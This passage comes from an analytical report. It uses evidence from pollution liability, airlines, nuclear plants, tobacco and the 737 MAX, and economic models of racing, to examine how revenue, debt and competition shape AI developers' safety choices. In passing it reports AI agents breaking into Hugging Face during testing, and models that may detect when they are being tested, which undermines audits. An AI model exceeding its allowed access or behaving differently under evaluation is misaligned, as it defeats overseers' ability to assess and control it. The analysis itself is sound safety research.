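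The ruling reduced parent companies' exposure only in the regions where courts had been stricter. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared plants in those regions with plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, the affected plants released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground and made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment hardly changed, so the extra waste came from spending less on keeping waste down rather than from producing more.

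The increase came mostly from subsidiaries with weak finances and from parents that were near financial distress or already owed money for pollution. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with share-price volatility. Investors seem to have understood what was at stake, because shares in the most exposed parents rose about 1 per cent around the time of the court hearing.

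The study's main weakness is that it relies on emissions reported by the plants themselves. If managers reported more honestly once they no longer feared the clean-up bill, the study would overstate the increase in pollution. Pollution-control work also fell, however, which makes it less likely that more honest reporting explains the whole increase. There is also reason not to expect too much from liability, because pollution rose by less than a tenth even after parent companies escaped a potentially ruinous bill, presumably because other rules still applied.

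The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a study by Lee and Bansal of 67 large American chemical groups. Only 6 per cent of the groups' sites carried out heavily polluting operations, and the worst polluters among them were overwhelmingly separated from the parent by many layers of ownership. This does not prove that the parents arranged their groups to avoid liability, since they may have acquired those plants by buying the companies that owned them.

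### Profits and accidents

Airlines offer a more direct test of whether poor firms are more dangerous. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 to test whether an airline's operating margin, its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, predicted its accidents the following year. She controlled for flight length, each airline's experience, the share of international flights, the hazards of flying in Alaska and the general improvement in safety over time.

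An increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's profit margin went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise. If profits had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this far from zero about 7 per cent of the time. But the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. That makes it unlikely that the link exists only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

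Rose found the strongest link among small airlines and no clear effect among large ones. She suggests that large carriers may find it easier to raise money in bad years, or that federal inspectors may give them less freedom to cut back on safety. She could not tell from the data whether airlines in trouble lacked the cash for safety, had less of a reputation to protect, or expected bankruptcy to spare them the cost of an accident. Only the last two explanations depend on how much an airline has to lose in the future, because an airline that runs out of cash may neglect maintenance however much its owners value the future.

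A later analysis by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, points in a different direction. According to the university, he studied 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For each 10 per cent that profitability fell below or rose above its target, the chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target, where a small saving could decide whether it got there. Madsen does not think that managers consciously trade safety for the target. If he is right about the pattern, a prosperous firm can become less safe merely because it is about to miss a profit target.

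From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they had more to gain from each day of operation. Some policymakers feared that profit-seeking companies would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that had not changed hands, and found that the sold reactors became safer and generated more electricity.

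Hausman explains that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. A reactor has to shut down when something goes wrong, and an owner that relies on market revenue earns nothing from it until it restarts. Much of the maintenance that keeps a reactor running also keeps it safe, so owners seeking profit have a reason to do it.

Some of the improvement may have come from better managers, because each sale changed both the managers and the way they earned money. The data also concern only smaller failures, since no American reactor melted down after the sales. An owner could reduce the faults that stop a reactor every few months while neglecting a rare fault that causes no stoppages before it destroys the reactor. Hausman also notes that some plants in the ageing American fleet may struggle to stay profitable in the long run. An owner who expects to close a plant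 soon has less future income to protect, so the incentive to run it safely may weaken as its equipment deteriorates.

### Owners who may not keep what they own

Governments confiscate property more readily in some countries than in others, so economists can also compare owners who expect to keep their property for different lengths of time. Deacon and Bohn (2000), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, estimated how a country's type of government and level of political violence affected investment. They used the estimates as an index of ownership security, then tested whether the index predicted how fast countries used up their forests and oil.

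Insecure ownership had opposite effects on forests and oil. Duke University's *Be careful what you wish for* recounts that, across 62 developing countries, forests shrank more where ownership was riskier. An owner who fears confiscation has reason to cut the trees now, since a few saws can fell a forest before anyone takes it away. The same fear could slow oil extraction, because an oilfield needs years of expensive exploration and drilling before it pays. War and weak government may also affect forests and oilfields in other ways, so the index of ownership risk probably captures more than owners' fears.

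Marine resources often have no owner. *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) applies Olson's term "roving bandits" to harvesters and markets that exhaust one fishing ground and move to the next before regulators can respond. Its clearest case is sea urchins. After Japan's stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, Japanese buyers turned to increasingly distant suppliers, reaching Maine in 1987.

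Maine's fishermen landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins that year and about 42 million in 1993, according to Johnson, Wilson and colleagues in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*. By 2009 the catch had fallen back to 1.45 million pounds. The state had limited licences in 1994 and given the industry a role in managing the fishery in 1996, but neither step stopped the decline.

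Many of the people who overfished the urchins lived nearby and had good reason to want urchins there in ten years. But no diver had a claim to any particular ledge, so a diver who left young urchins to grow could expect someone else to take them. Maine's lobster fishermen had a better record of conservation, which Johnson and colleagues attribute partly to rules that match the local groups in which they work. The University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries* also contrasts the urchin collapse with the lobstermen's habit of conserving their stock.

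This case history is not a controlled test, and the urchin and lobster fisheries differ in more than ownership. Johnson and colleagues also relied on interviews with only a handful of people in the urchin trade. Even so, the case shows why a long future in a place may not be enough to make people hold back, because they must also be able to collect the benefit.

### Long-lived companies that did harm anyway

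By 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. The big cigarette companies were profitable and expected to be in business for decades, yet they spent much of the following decades disputing the evidence. In 1998 the largest American manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They raised their prices to cover much of the cost and kept selling cigarettes.

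A smoker usually falls ill decades after starting, and even then it is hard to prove that one company's cigarettes were responsible. Both facts reduce the present cost of the harm to the company. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a $1 billion bill due in 30 years is worth $57 million today. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the figure falls to less than $6 million. Even a company that expects to survive that long therefore has little financial reason to prevent the harm. Cigarette companies also could not remove the danger without giving up their product, whereas an airline can service its aircraft more often and keep flying.

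The companies behind leaded petrol responded differently to different victims. General Motors and its partners began selling the fuel in 1923, after their researchers found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 several workers at a New Jersey refinery went mad and died from handling the compound. Newspapers reported the deaths and the manufacturer suspended sales. It resumed them in 1926, with new precautions in the factories. Lead from exhaust pipes harmed far more people, especially children, but slowly, and no parent could trace the harm to a particular company. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

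Boeing's 737 MAX does not fit this explanation. A crash kills passengers at once, and investigators can usually find the cause. Boeing was also a long-established company that hoped to sell the aircraft for decades. But Airbus had launched a more efficient rival, and Boeing wanted to respond quickly with an updated 737 that airlines could fly without expensive pilot retraining. Software on the new aircraft could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. In 2020, investigators for a US House committee reported that cost and schedule pressure had compromised safety.

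The first crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. Boeing defended the aircraft, and it stayed in service until a second crash killed 157 more in March 2019. By early 2020 Boeing estimated its own costs at more than $18 billion. Boeing therefore had a lot to lose, but managers respond only to the danger they think they face. In the earlier model, a firm weighs extra profit against the added hazard multiplied by its stake. If its managers believe the hazard is a tenth of its true size, they act as well-informed managers would if the firm had a tenth as much at stake. A race against a competitor makes this error more likely because it makes managers want to believe that the quick design is safe.

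### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like airlines, have a business reason to prevent faults that their customers notice. They have less business reason to prevent harm to outsiders, particularly if it builds up slowly or if several companies' systems could have caused it. In this respect they are closer to the sellers of leaded petrol. The comparison suggests that a developer's good record with its customers is poor evidence of how it will treat everyone else.

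Developers' wealth offers only limited reassurance. The studies of oil and airlines found their clearest effects among small firms, and neither shows that a large company becomes more careful as it grows. Like the smallest Texas drillers, even a rich developer would be unable to pay for the worst harms it could cause. The Texas rule worked as far as it did because insurers could estimate the cost of a neglected well and knew which drillers had neglected wells before.

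The contrast between forests and oilfields also has a counterpart in AI. A trained model is like a standing forest because its developer has already paid for it and can profit from it quickly. A developer that expects a rival to overtake it soon has a reason to deploy the model widely before that happens. Training the next model is more like drilling for oil. It requires a large investment up front, which the same fear might discourage. But this part of the comparison is doubtful, because a developer may hope to keep its market by building the next model first, whereas an oil company cannot prevent confiscation by drilling faster.

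The most serious difference is in the number of accidents. Rose had 726 airline-years of data, with an average of 1.35 accidents in each, and still could not settle whether profits mattered for large carriers. No AI catastrophe has occurred, but that is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If five developers each operated for four years with a 14 per cent annual risk of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of none occurring, so a clean record of that length could rule out only very high risks.

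Smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026, might fill some of the gap. Rose similarly used aviation "incidents" as a second test. These are events, such as near-collisions, that do no serious damage, and in the 1980s they were almost thirty times as common as accidents. Small airlines with higher profits reported fewer incidents, as the theory predicts, but large airlines with higher profits reported more. The large airlines may have become less safe or more willing to report, and the data could not show which. When air traffic controllers received software that reported aircraft flying too close together, recorded near-collisions rose, though the actual number apparently did not change.

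A developer that searches hard for dangerous behaviour and publishes what it finds will likewise look worse than one that does not search. Small failures also give useful warning only if they have the same causes as large ones. Aviation has had enough accidents for researchers to compare their causes with those of incidents. Boeing could also correct the 737 MAX's software after the crashes and return the plane to service. If the first AI catastrophe is unrecoverable, nobody will be able to make that comparison or correct the system that caused it.

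## How does dependence on revenue from a risky system affect the pace of deployment?

A frontier AI developer often has to choose between caution and sales, because customers pay most for the newest and most capable systems. The pressure to deploy quickly comes from revenue that a delay would lose. If customers would keep paying for the present model whatever the company did next, it could take its time, even if its revenue were large. The pressure grows if the company has bills to pay during the delay or investors who put in money expecting growth.

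### The revenue that a delay would lose

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow found that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive industry does, because part of the profit from the new product replaces profit the monopolist was already earning. Economists call this the **replacement effect**. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's earnings from $20 billion to $30 billion a year. Releasing it gains the developer $10 billion a year, while a newcomer with the same model would gain the full $30 billion. A six-month delay would therefore cost the established developer $5 billion and the newcomer $15 billion.

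Arrow assumed that no competitor could enter the monopolist's market, but AI developers have no such protection. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2026 that a leading model stays ahead for a median of about seven weeks. If a rival releases a better model seven weeks into the delay, and profit from the old model drops to $5 billion a year, the developer forgoes $10 billion a year for the first seven weeks and $25 billion a year for the other 19, or about $10.5 billion in all. If the rival also reduced the new model's potential profit to $25 billion a year, the delay would still cost about $8.7 billion.

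Whether the developer waits depends on what six months of safety work would achieve. If the work would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and the firm's future stake is $300 billion, the work is worth $6 billion to the firm. If its old profits are secure, waiting costs only $5 billion, so it will wait. If a rival is seven weeks behind, waiting would cost more than $6 billion, so the firm will release at once, even though the new model is no safer than in the first case.

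An established firm can have more reason to hurry than a newcomer. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist loses more from a newcomer's arrival than the newcomer gains, because competition lowers prices. If a monopolist earns $30 billion a year alone and each firm would earn $12 billion after the newcomer arrived, the monopolist would pay up to $18 billion a year to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay only up to $12 billion to enter. This argument fits frontier AI less well, since several developers already share the market and none can shut the others out by releasing first.

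The share of a developer's revenue that depends on new models is hard to measure. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. That probably overstates the dependence, because some customers who moved to the new models would have stayed with the old ones if Anthropic had released nothing. But Anthropic itself attributes customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models in a draft prospectus, according to Wang and Soni's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the draft, the company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to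 Humanity'* reports that Anthropic also concedes in the draft that competitive pressure pushes it to keep releasing more capable models.

OpenAI's experience in late 2026 gives a rough idea of how a disappointing release affects revenue. Sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2, had a weak debut, and OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annualised revenue, or run rate, scales up a recent short period to a full year, so it falls quickly when customers leave. Over those two months, a good new model therefore seems to have mattered more for growth than for keeping existing revenue. However, two months is a short time, and OpenAI also changed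 some prices that autumn.

Falling prices add to the pressure to expand. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of AI text processing fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents by October 2026. A developer whose prices fell that far would have to sell 34 times as much to earn the same revenue. Prices for leading models have fallen less, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by only 20 per cent that September. But freely downloadable models trail the best paid-access models by only about four months, so a developer that wants to keep charging a premium has to stay ahead of them.

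### Bills that fall due regardless

A developer has to reserve computing capacity a year or more before it knows how much its customers will use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and made an operating loss of $693 million, compared with $2.14 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). The prospectus it published that October shows that it must pay Google at least $114.5 billion for computing, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes most of this money even if it doesn't use the capacity. But about 80 per cent of its revenue came from customers who pay according to use, and Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026) notes that many of its customers can cut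 or cancel their spending at any time.

These obligations have grown quickly. Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancelable computing commitments at the end of 2025, and its total long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). An amended prospectus in November put all its purchases and leases at $895.4 billion, The Tech Portal reports. The later totals are not fully binding because they include contracts that Anthropic can end early. For example, it agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Either company can end that arrangement with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

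Fixed bills can change how much risk a company's owners want to take. Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained why in a 1976 study of firms that borrow. Lenders have first claim on what a firm earns, up to the amount it owes, and the owners keep the rest. If the firm fails, limited liability protects the owners from having to cover the shortfall. The owners therefore keep all the extra gains from an unusually good result but share the losses from a bad one with the lenders. When owners respond by choosing a gamble that is bad for the firm as a whole, economists call it **risk-shifting**.

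Suppose a developer can release a model cautiously and earn $25 billion for certain, or release it boldly and earn either $40 billion or nothing, with even odds. The bold release is worth $20 billion on average, so a firm without debts prefers caution. If the firm owes $30 billion, a cautious release bankrupts it, and the lenders take the whole $25 billion, leaving the owners nothing. A bold release gives the owners an even chance of keeping $10 billion, so they prefer it. Their average payoff rises to $5 billion, while the lenders' falls from $25 billion to $15 billion.

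| Amount owed | Owners keep after a cautious release | Owners keep on average after a bold release |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| $30 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |

Once the firm owes more than $10 billion, the owners prefer the bold release because the lenders would bear part of the loss if it failed. This happens even though a cautious release would still cover the debt easily, so a firm can start taking excessive risks well before it is in serious financial trouble.

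Jensen and Meckling thought lenders would anticipate a gamble and charge more interest or write restrictions into the loan. Those protections suit ordinary business failure better than catastrophe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. A lender has some reason to fear that outcome, but a higher interest rate would not protect it. Amazon and Google may restrain Anthropic less than ordinary lenders would, since they supply it with computing, resell its models and own large stakes in it. If Anthropic struggled, they might relax its contracts to protect their shares, and they also stand to gain from a bold release that succeeds.

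In February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic was not buying far more computing because committing to too much could bankrupt it. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate it could pass $1 trillion by the time newly reserved data centres were ready. But if he bought computing on that scale and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" (Fortune, 2026).

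Anthropic has stayed well short of that bet. According to its November filing, $69.8 billion of its commitments were due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion, before fees, by selling shares in November. That would cover commitments at the same rate for more than three years with no revenue, leaving aside wages and other costs. Risk-shifting therefore probably has little influence on Anthropic at present.

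That could change if growth stalled while the bills rose. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns of strained liquidity and a greater risk of default if it grows more slowly than expected. It may also borrow more. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and that Amodei told CNBC he hoped to reach investment grade and use debt in future.

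OpenAI is closer to the indebted firm in the example. It has around $750 billion of computing commitments by the end of the decade, and it loses far more money than Anthropic on less revenue. Spread evenly over four years, those commitments come to about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue in November. It finished September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it is not about to run out of money, but it needs either rapid growth or more investment. The theory predicts that OpenAI will take more risks with its releases than Anthropic. However, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn on safety grounds, which is some evidence against this prediction.

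Fixed computing contracts can encourage expansion even at a firm with no risk of bankruptcy. If a wider release would bring in $10 billion a year and require $5 billion of computing, a developer that buys computing as needed gains $5 billion, while one that has already paid for idle capacity gains the full $10 billion. With $300 billion in future value at stake, the first developer would accept up to 1.7 percentage points of added yearly risk of losing it, and the second up to 3.3 points. This effect disappears when customers already use all the capacity, so it should be strongest after a developer has overestimated demand.

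### Share prices that assume growth

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They later fell below $83 for a time, but by early December were 45 per cent above that price.

In June, OpenAI confidentially filed to go public, and investors expected it to list in the autumn. But in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. OpenAI's executives have since pointed to early 2027 for a listing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026).

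Most of Anthropic's share price depends on future growth. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Its annualised third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. If it kept 30 per cent of that as profit indefinitely without growing, it would be worth about $200 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The remaining $1.3 trillion would have to come from growth. The research firm New Constructs, which called the offering the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026", valued the company at just $150 billion.

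With expectations this high, a developer can lose hundreds of billions of dollars in market value even while its revenue is growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose by 145 per cent in the second quarter and about 45 per cent in the third. After a company briefing on its finances in October, prospective buyers cut their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, and cut them again after technology shares fell.

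OpenAI's investors had a similar shock over its revenue. Reports in late September put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but documents then shared with its backers showed about $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Business Today attributes the higher figure to investors adding 70 per cent growth to an earlier figure of $40 billion, although the two numbers should not have been combined. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC instead that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships and was meant to make OpenAI comparable with Anthropic. OpenAI later reduced the size of its funding round and sold shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking about $1.4 trillion.

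A lower share price matters most to a company that still has to raise money. If OpenAI sold a 5 per cent stake at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would receive $62.5 billion, and a 10 per cent lower valuation would reduce that by $6.25 billion. It therefore has a strong reason to show growth before it lists. Anthropic has just raised money and can ignore its share price for longer, although a low price would still make later fundraising more expensive and its employees' shares less attractive.

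Investors can also encourage haste, because they see a developer's revenue each quarter but know much less about how thoroughly it tests its models. Suppose a developer can add $1 billion to this year's profit by testing less. If investors think the extra profit will last and value the company at 20 times its yearly profit, its market value rises by $20 billion. Experienced investors know that any developer can do this, so they discount all reported profits. But that also penalises a developer that tests properly, because investors cannot tell it from the others, and its managers are tempted to cut testing too. In the economist Jeremy Stein's 1989 model of this problem, managers sacrifice the company's future to improve current earnings even though nobody is deceived.

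Developers could weaken the trap by publishing evidence of their safety work. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic has pledged to disclose more about how it uses its models to build later ones, although it did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, but this is only weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

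### Sharing out the computing

Developers use the same kind of chips to serve customers, build stronger models and study whether those models are safe. Until new data centres open, using more computing for one of these leaves less for the others. Anthropic has said that about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If 6 per cent of the research computing goes to safety, that is 2.4 units. To double that amount, the developer could cut the computing it uses for customers by 4 per cent or the computing it uses to develop new capabilities by about 6 per cent. Neither cut is very large, but the first would reduce revenue immediately and the second might let a rival move ahead.

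A profit-maximizing developer divides its computing among customers, capability research and safety research so that an extra unit is worth the same in each. A unit used for customers earns money now, while one used for capability research raises the profit expected from later models. A unit used for safety research lowers the hazard rate, and its value to the firm is that reduction multiplied by the firm's future stake. If the last unit used for customers brings in $1 billion a year and the stake is $300 billion, the developer moves another unit to safety research only if that would lower the yearly hazard by at least a third of a percentage point.

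Strong demand increases the revenue a developer gives up to do safety research. If customers would pay $2 billion for the same unit, safety research has to lower the hazard by two-thirds of a point to justify using it. The developer's stake may rise with demand, and if it also doubles, the required reduction returns to a third of a point. A temporary rush of customers raises today's revenue much more than the stake, so it is more likely to displace safety research than growth that investors expect to last would be.

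The rush can also slow the development of stronger models in the short run, because customers use computing capacity that researchers wanted. Later, the developer spends its new revenue on more capacity, which supports both deployment and development. How soon this happens depends on how quickly suppliers can deliver it.

If demand falls and a developer still has to pay for chips that customers are not using, it can give them to safety researchers at almost no extra cost. In principle, that makes a fall in demand a good time for safety work. But the company would also be short of revenue, and its managers might prefer to use the chips to finish the next product. Money is a constraint too. Anthropic tells investors that it has to divide its limited funds between computing, expensive staff and safety.

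### Which customers pay for safety

Customers could slow a careless developer by buying from a safer one. Anthropic relies partly on customers doing this. According to KSAT, it presents itself to businesses as the responsible choice. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic said it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, but it also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

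Business customers have strong reasons to pay for safety when they would bear the losses themselves. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent that has a 2 per cent chance each year of making mistaken payments that cost the bank $50 million. The bank would pay up to $1 million a year for an agent that never did this. Now suppose that using the agent also adds one in ten million to the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected cost is again $1 million a year, but almost all of it falls on other people, so the bank would pay almost nothing to avoid it.

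Individual consumers have less ability to judge a model and less money at stake. They can notice offensive answers or invented facts, and parents may care a great deal about how a chatbot treats children. But someone paying a small monthly subscription will not commission tests of whether the model can help make a weapon. Free users have even less bargaining power, although a developer that sells advertising has reason to avoid scandals that would put off advertisers. Advertising may also reduce a developer's need for riskier products. OpenAI's advertising business recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, which the company can earn from chat without giving agents more autonomy.

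Governments have the strongest means of checking a developer's claims, because they can demand access before they buy and they employ experts in weapons and espionage. They also care about harm to the public, which a private customer can ignore. But a government may want fewer restrictions on its own use. Anthropic refused to remove guardrails against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the US Department of Defense, a large buyer, because it considered them important for safety. The government penalised Anthropic by excluding it from the Pentagon's supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision.

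Even when most customers value safety, a developer may have little reason to provide it. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a monopolist that charges everyone the same price chooses quality to suit the customers closest to leaving. Suppose better safeguards cost $500,000 per customer and are worth $900,000 to the average one, but only $100,000 to a customer who is about to switch to a rival. The developer can add only $100,000 to its price without losing that customer, so it may leave the safeguards out. It could instead negotiate separately with each large business and sell stronger safeguards to those that want them. This would protect the businesses that bought them, but the dangers to outsiders would remain.

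Customers will also pay more for a safer model only if they can tell that it is safer. Suppose a safeguard costs the developer $4 million and a customer would pay $10 million more for a model that has it. If the customer has only a 30 per cent chance of being able to tell, the developer expects $3 million in extra revenue, which is less than the safeguard costs, and leaves it out. An independent audit that raised this chance above 40 per cent would make the safeguard profitable. AI models are difficult to audit, however, because they may detect when someone is testing them. Anthropic warns investors that this creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If the developer cannot reliably measure its model's safety, a customer is unlikely to be able to.

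Spending patterns show that some customers will pay more for a better model, but not which qualities they are paying for. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Anthropic's customers may value safety, but they may equally be paying for a model that writes better code.

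Some customers prefer a developer that checks less. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, more than its $1.26 billion operating loss over the same period. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. Many of the violations may have been commercial rather than dangerous, but stricter enforcement would still directly cost the company revenue.

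Safety that customers pay for can also speed up deployment, because businesses give an agent more permissions once they trust it to make fewer mistakes. If a safeguard halves the danger of each task, and customers respond by giving the agent three times as many tasks, the total danger rises by half. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. The company does not know how much of that growth came from greater trust, and some of the extra use was surely harmless. But a developer that makes its agents more reliable should expect people to use them more, so the hazard rate will fall only if the danger per task falls faster than use grows.

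### How one firm's accident can hurt the others

An accident at one developer could reduce sales for all of them, partly because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company was careless or the technology itself is dangerous. The leading developers also train similar systems in similar ways, so a fault in one system may exist in the others.

Suppose customers think there is a 20 per cent chance that every developer's models share a dangerous flaw. If the flaw exists, a given developer has a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident this year, compared with 1 per cent if it doesn't. After an accident at that developer, customers should raise their estimate of the chance of a shared flaw to 71 per cent. They then have good reason to buy less from every developer, including those that have had no accidents.

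Governments may react in the same way. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany permanently closed eight reactors that year and decided to phase out the rest, although their owners had nothing to do with the Japanese plant. A single AI accident could similarly lead to rules that restrict every developer's products, particularly if investigators took a long time to find the cause.

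Shared losses weaken each firm's reason to prevent an accident. Suppose an accident at any one of five equal developers would cost each of them $20 billion, or $100 billion in total. A safety measure that lowers the chance of an accident by 1 percentage point would save the industry $1 billion on average, but the developer that pays for it would save only $200 million. A developer also gains less from a good safety record if customers abandon it along with its careless rivals. If customers could instead identify the developer responsible and move to the safest one, a careless developer would lose more and a safe one would gain sales.

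The incidents of 2026 have not produced either response on a visible scale. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew faster in the third quarter, even though the company had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, but thezvi attributes this mainly to users who disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's. The break-ins happened during testing and harmed few customers, so buyers had little reason to leave. OpenAI's sales stalled in the autumn, and people familiar with its finances blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2.

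## Why might firms race even when they expect to lose by it?

The firm in the earlier examples took its rivals' behaviour as given. In a race, each firm's best choice depends on what the others do, and all of them may end up worse off than if they had all gone slowly. They may even expect an outright loss, so that each would prefer that nobody built the technology at all. Several economic models show how this can happen even when firms calculate correctly. The models differ mainly in whether greater danger makes firms more careful.

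### Teams that give up safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

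A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 minus its hostility to its rivals if another team's AI succeeds. A team with no hostility therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a fully hostile team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Let n be the number of teams, e their hostility, s their safety level and μ the range of skill, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because the project works with probability s and the team then avoids seeing a rival succeed. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

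se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. This outcome is a **Nash equilibrium**, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1, two fully hostile teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its chance of success is 25 per cent. If both chose complete safety, each would succeed half the time. But neither would stick to that, because a team that cut its safety slightly would gain twice as much from winning more often as it would lose from the added risk of failing after it won.

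The same model gives the risk of disaster for other numbers of teams, other levels of hostility and other states of knowledge. These figures again take μ as 1:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |
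| Two teams, half hostility | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half hostility | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, more teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With hostility between teams at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 4, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

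Less hostility always reduces the risk, since a team loses less when a rival succeeds. Knowledge of skill increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak takes more chances, and when everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Whether public or private knowledge is worse depends on the other conditions. Public knowledge is safer for the two half-hostile teams in the table, but if they were fully hostile and μ were 2, the risk would be 42 per cent with public knowledge and 33 per cent with private.

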